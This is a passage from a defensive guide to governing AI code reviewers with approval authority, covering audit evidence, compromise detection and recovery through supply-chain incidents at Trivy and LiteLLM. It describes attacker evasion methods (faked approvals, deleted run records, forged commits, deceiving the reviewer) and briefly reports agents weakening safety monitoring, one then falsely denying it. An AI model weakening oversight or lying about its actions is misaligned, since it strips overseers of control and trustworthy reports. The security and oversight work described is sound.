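According to Vercel, such frameworks require a company to show that it authorises, documents, tests and approves changes through a consistent process, but they don't specifically require a person to review every change. Qodo's *SOC 2 and ISO compliance for code review* likewise explains that no universal rule sets the number of human approvals. Each company chooses controls to suit its risks and commitments, but they must be specific enough to test. For example, "AI reviews low-risk changes" would be hard to test, while "The AI can never approve a change to the refund code"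 is much easier because an auditor can inspect the rule and look for exceptions.

Auditors also want evidence that the company followed its controls. CodeAnt AI, another vendor, says this includes a linked request for each change, records of testing and proof that a qualified reviewer approved the change. A SOC 2 Type II audit examines how controls worked over a period, typically 12 months, so the company must keep its logs at least that long and protect them from tampering.

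Rewind prepared a document that lists, for each relevant control, the mechanism that satisfies it and the evidence an auditor can request. For every AI-approved change, Rewind keeps the review's reasoning, the risk grade, the test results, and a record of the merge and who triggered it. These records can be better evidence than a human approval, which at Vercel often came without a comment.

Companies differ on what counts as the approval. Ona treats the human merge as the approval for SOC 2, which Stark says makes the system acceptable to auditors. Intercom lets the AI's approval stand without a human reviewer, and consulted its auditor, Schellman, before expanding the system. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, a forum discussion hosted by the compliance-software company Vanta, a user asks whether anyone has passed an audit with AI-only review, and how to stop Vanta's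 automated tests from flagging every such merge as an exception. A company should ask its own auditor these questions before it grants the authority.

An audit mainly checks whether a company followed its own process. If the AI approved a malicious change to the account-number library, the records could still be in order, with a written rationale, passing tests and an authorised merge. The payments company should therefore keep the results of its planted-change tests, including the changes the reviewer missed, with its audit evidence.

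## Detecting a compromise and withdrawing authority

Someone can steal an AI approver's key even after the approver has passed every test. The harm then depends largely on how soon somebody notices. The exposure window lasts from a compromise until the AI's authority is withdrawn, and the company has to recheck everything the AI approved in that time.

### What each failure looks like in the records

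A thief who uses the reviewer's credentials usually leaves an approval with no matching review run. The reviewer's software normally fetches a particular commit, calls the model and records a verdict before it posts an approval, but a thief who sends an approval straight to GitHub skips those steps. Ordinary code can compare approvals with runs every few minutes and raise an alarm when an approval has no matching run. The check fails if the thief controls the reviewer's server, because they can then fake a run as well.

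The thief may also use the credential from an unfamiliar network address. A reviewer on the company's own servers contacts GitHub from a few known addresses, so a request from any other address is suspicious. Programs also send a name when they contact GitHub, and Datadog Security Labs noticed one campaign whose program used the name "request". An attacker can easily change that name, so its absence is only weak evidence that a request is legitimate. Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, published advice to watch for workflows that start for unusual reasons and for commits by bot accounts. A reviewer that only approves changes should never write a commit, so even one commit in its name should trigger an alert.

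A rule change that bypassed normal review may mean that someone has tampered with the policy file. An administrator might have pushed it directly to the main branch, or briefly switched off branch protection. Any such change should trigger an alarm that goes to someone other than the person who made it. This alarm won't catch a harmful rule that a busy colleague approved, so the payments company could also keep a separate copy of its list of protected paths and raise an alarm whenever the AI approves a change to one of them.

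When the AI is working as designed but approves a malicious change, the records look normal. The review took place, the right server posted the approval and nobody changed a rule. A sudden fall in objections may be the only sign. Suppose the payments reviewer makes an average of five security comments a day. If the comments arrive at random, the chance of a day with none is less than 1% (e⁻⁵), so someone should investigate when that happens. The cause might be a harmful line in an instruction file, a suppressed warning or a model upgrade. But an attacker who deceives the AI about a single change won't affect its comments on the others, so the company is more likely to discover that change from a customer's complaint or by re-reading a sample of approvals.

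### Keeping records beyond the agent's reach

These signs are useful only if the attacker can't erase them. The agent may also interfere with the records. In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's account of two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so.

The company should copy each record to a separate system as soon as the event happens. The reviewer needs permission only to add records there, not to change or delete them. That system should have different administrators from the repository, and an alarm should sound if records stop arriving. The reviewer shouldn't have write permission for GitHub Actions, which would let it delete the records of past runs.

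Each record should include the commit, the model version, and the versions of the prompt and policy file. Without these details, the company can't work out which approvals relied on an altered rule. The record shouldn't include credentials. LiteLLM's incident reports describe a bug, found in March 2026, that could copy API keys into logs in plain text, where anyone with log access could read them.

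### The November 2026 campaign

On 10 November, an attacker began using stolen GitHub tokens to find repositories where they could run code. The security company Aikido described the attack in *wfx-loot campaign pushes CI secret stealer to tens of thousands of repositories*. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports that Aikido counted 4,837 compromised accounts that had opened pull requests in 61,764 repositories. The pull requests were harmless and tested where the accounts had write access. In at least 1,835 of these repositories, about 3%, the attacker went on to run a program that stole secrets.

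StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* explains how the attacker hid this. After the program ran on GitHub's automation service, the attacker reverted the commit and deleted the record of the run, usually within a minute. An owner who checked the main branch five minutes later would have found the correct code, but the secrets would already have been stolen. One remaining sign was a gap in the numbers that GitHub assigns to runs. If run 212 comes straight after run 210, somebody has probably deleted run 211.

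GitHub had issued some of the stolen tokens to the hosting company Fly.io, whose GitHub App could act for developers who had connected their accounts. StepSecurity doesn't know how the attacker got these tokens and found no evidence of a breach at Fly.io. A company investigating a theft should therefore check which outside services can act for its developers, as well as the developers' own passwords and tokens.

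Replacing the stolen secrets didn't necessarily shut the attacker out, because the program also tried to change victims' Amazon and Microsoft cloud accounts so that the attacker could return. Blocking the attacker's known network addresses stopped working after two days, when new copies of the program began sending the secrets through the messaging service Telegram. A firewall that allowed only approved addresses would still have blocked that route.

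The program collected the kinds of secrets that an AI reviewer's runner often holds, including keys for OpenAI and Anthropic, though the attacker didn't have to deceive any AI reviewer.

### Trivy's incomplete recovery

In February 2026, hackerbot-claw took over the repository of Trivy, Aqua Security's vulnerability scanner. Aqua disclosed the breach on 1 March and replaced credentials, but some of the old ones still worked. Aqua's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) confirms that these enabled a second attack.

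On 19 March, the attacker published a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels for the GitHub tool that runs it, so projects that requested an old, trusted version received the attacker's code. Wiz, a cloud security company, also attributes the attack to credentials that Aqua hadn't replaced.

The security advisory *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (GitHub, 2026) suggests how the attacker might have kept access. Aqua took a few days to replace the credentials and didn't revoke them all at once, so an attacker with one working token could have stolen the new secrets as Aqua created them. The advisory presents this only as a possibility, and the attacker may instead have used a credential that Aqua missed.

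Aqua says it contained the March attack in about three hours, but the advisory shows that some of the redirected labels delivered malicious code for about twelve hours. Three days later, the attacker used separately stolen Docker Hub credentials to publish two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a public store of ready-to-run software. The attacker also made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. Aqua found this activity while bringing in outside investigators.

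### LiteLLM's unrevoked master key

In March, someone published malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects other software to language models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* says that credentials stolen through the Trivy attack may have made this possible. LiteLLM paused its releases and built a new release system with stronger separation. In October, an attacker got in through a key for a different system.

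*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to a configuration file that LiteLLM put in a public repository on 27 May. The file contained the master key for a platform that ran the company's coding agents. LiteLLM soon noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but it never revoked the master key. An attacker used that key on 10 October, 136 days after the exposure.

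The agents needed a GitHub token to open pull requests, and LiteLLM had given them an unrestricted one from the account that owned its GitHub organisation. The attacker stole this token, which allowed them to change every repository, and used it to steal tokens from two engineers. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that minutes later the attacker deleted the records of the jobs involved.

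On 21 October, the attacker tried to make the release system fetch its code from a lookalike repository. They couldn't get the change approved, so they used the owner's token to override the rules. A release normally also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but that week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to speed up releases, letting any engineer approve a release that another had started. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

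LiteLLM first said that the attacker had defeated "multiple independent security controls" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Jensen and Wang's later account shows that the controls were not independent, because the owner's token let the attacker override the repository's rules and steal the engineers' tokens. Jensen and Wang add that the attacker could also have used it to remove the physical-device requirement. Like the stolen administrator's account in the payments example, this one credential was enough to defeat the controls.

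LiteLLM learned of the malicious release about 80 minutes after it appeared. PyPI, the registry for Python packages, froze it soon afterwards, but people had already downloaded it about 49,000 times, according to a Wiz estimate that Martin reports. Between 91 and 31 minutes before publication, the attacker had overridden the branch protection and altered the release system. An alarm triggered by these changes might have prevented the release, but it was between three and four in the morning Pacific time, so it would have had to wake someone or block releases automatically.

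### Suspending the reviewer and restoring human review

Once a company suspects a compromise, it should withdraw the AI's authority before it investigates the cause. If the company owns the reviewer's app, it should suspend the app, which cuts off existing tokens, and delete all of the app's private keys, which stops a thief from making new ones. A customer of an outside vendor can't delete the vendor's key, but can suspend the app in its own organisation.

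The company should also pause deployments, turn off auto-merge and dismiss the AI's approvals on open pull requests, because a harmful change the AI has already approved could still merge. LiteLLM went further, locking its public registries and removing every member from its GitHub organisation except one account that it was sure the attacker hadn't reached. That is disruptive but sensible when a company can't tell which accounts the attacker controls.

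Next, the company should require human review of every change. An administrator whose account is known to be safe should restore the policy file, CODEOWNERS and branch protection from copies made before the exposure window, because the attacker may have altered the current versions.

Human review helps only if the reviewers still control their accounts. At LiteLLM, someone who had taken over two engineers' accounts could have started and approved a release without either engineer knowing. Until the payments company has replaced its staff's credentials, it could ask both people involved in an urgent change to confirm it by phone.

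### Replacing every secret

The company should then replace every secret that the runner could reach, including cloud keys, publishing tokens, model providers' keys and any developer's personal token. It should stop the jobs that read these secrets and revoke all the old ones before creating new ones. Otherwise, the attacker may be able to use an old token that still works to steal the new secrets, as may have happened at Trivy.

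One person should keep the list, try each old credential after it is revoked, and cross it off only when GitHub or the relevant service rejects it. This test would have revealed that LiteLLM's master key had not been revoked and that Cline had deleted the wrong token. The company should also look for accounts, keys and permissions created since the compromise began, because replacing the old secrets doesn't remove them.

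Registries can help by revoking publishing tokens. After a similar campaign in 2025, PyPI checked for compromised accounts, invalidated the affected projects' tokens and told their maintainers (PyPI, 2025).

### Re-examining 120 approvals

If the payments company's reviewer approves 40 changes a day and an attacker has the reviewer's key for three days, the company has 120 approvals to re-examine. It should list them from its protected logs rather than the current main branch, because the attacker may have reverted a change after using it. It should also look for commits that reached the main branch without approval.

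The table shows one possible order, with each approval placed in the first group that fits.

| Order | Approved changes | Number | Reason for the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No matching review run | 4 | A thief probably posted these approvals |
| 2 | Rules, instruction files, workflows and release scripts | 8 | They could let the attacker back in or affect later changes |
| 3 | Account-number library and other code that handles money | 18 | Customers could be losing money now |
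| 4 | Other changes already in production | 70 | They may be doing harm that nobody has noticed |
| 5 | Changes not yet in production | 20 | They can't harm customers while deployments are paused |

If each review takes 15 minutes, all 120 will take 30 hours. The first three groups will take seven and a half hours, so three engineers could finish them in a morning. They should judge the code without seeing the AI's original verdict. Another model could help sort the remaining changes, but it shouldn't clear any of them, because it might miss the same flaw.

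The company may be able to shorten the list once it knows what went wrong. If a thief had only the app's key and the reviewer's server was safe, the approvals with no matching run are the most suspect. If someone altered the policy file, ordinary code can apply the old rules to all 120 changes and pick out those that should have gone to a human. If the model was deceived, the records can't narrow the list in this way, because a bad approval has the same records as a good one. The reviewers could start with other changes by the same author or with similar explanations.

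The length of the exposure window matters more than any of these shortcuts. If the payments company had left a key exposed for as long as LiteLLM did, 147 days would have passed between the leak and the malicious release, and its AI would have approved 5,880 changes. If the company could tell from reliable logs that the thief first used the key 11 days before the release, it would have to re-examine only 440 of them. It would need logs from the full 147 days to establish that, so it couldn't do so if it deleted its logs after 90 days.

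While people work through the list, the company could roll production back to the last version from before the exposure window. This protects customers sooner but removes three days of legitimate fixes, possibly including security fixes.

### Checking released software

A release can contain malicious code even when the project's repository is clean. The malicious code in Trivy never reached the project's main branch, and the two later versions on Docker Hub had no matching release on GitHub. At LiteLLM, the company's own release system built and signed the malicious package from a lookalike repository, so checking the signature would not have exposed it.

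The company should therefore list every version in each registry and match it to an approved commit and an authorised release. If a version has no match, the company should withdraw it and tell users when it was available. It can rebuild the matching versions on a fresh machine and compare the results with what it published.

The names and dates on commits are weak evidence of who made them and when. Trivy's attacker copied the original authors, dates and messages onto forged commits. Aqua Security identified the forgeries partly because they lacked GitHub's signature and because commits dated 2021 followed one dated March 2026. Aqua advises users to request the tool by a commit's full identifier, which an attacker can't redirect the way they can a version label.

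Signing keys also need replacing if the attacker could have used them. LiteLLM replaced the key for its Docker images two days after the attack, and in November it began signing releases without a stored key, according to its incident reports.

### Restoring authority in stages

The company should restore the AI's authority only after it has removed the malicious code, closed the route the attacker used, confirmed that every old credential fails and finished re-examining the approvals. A few days without suspicious activity are not enough evidence that an attacker has gone, since Trivy's attacker returned three days after Aqua thought it had contained the attack.

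The reviewer should come back as a new app with a new key and only the permissions it needs. It should repeat its planted-change tests, including a version of the attack that succeeded, and then run silently. The payments company could next let it approve documentation, then ordinary code, and finally the account-number library. If the original failure happened because the model was deceived, a new key won't fix it, and the library should become a protected path until the reviewer can reliably catch that kind of change.

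Engineers will want automatic approval back quickly, especially if 40 changes a day are waiting for a human. LiteLLM had relaxed its release rule for a similar reason days before the attack. Any temporary exception the payments company allows during recovery should expire automatically, as Rewind's suppressed warnings do.
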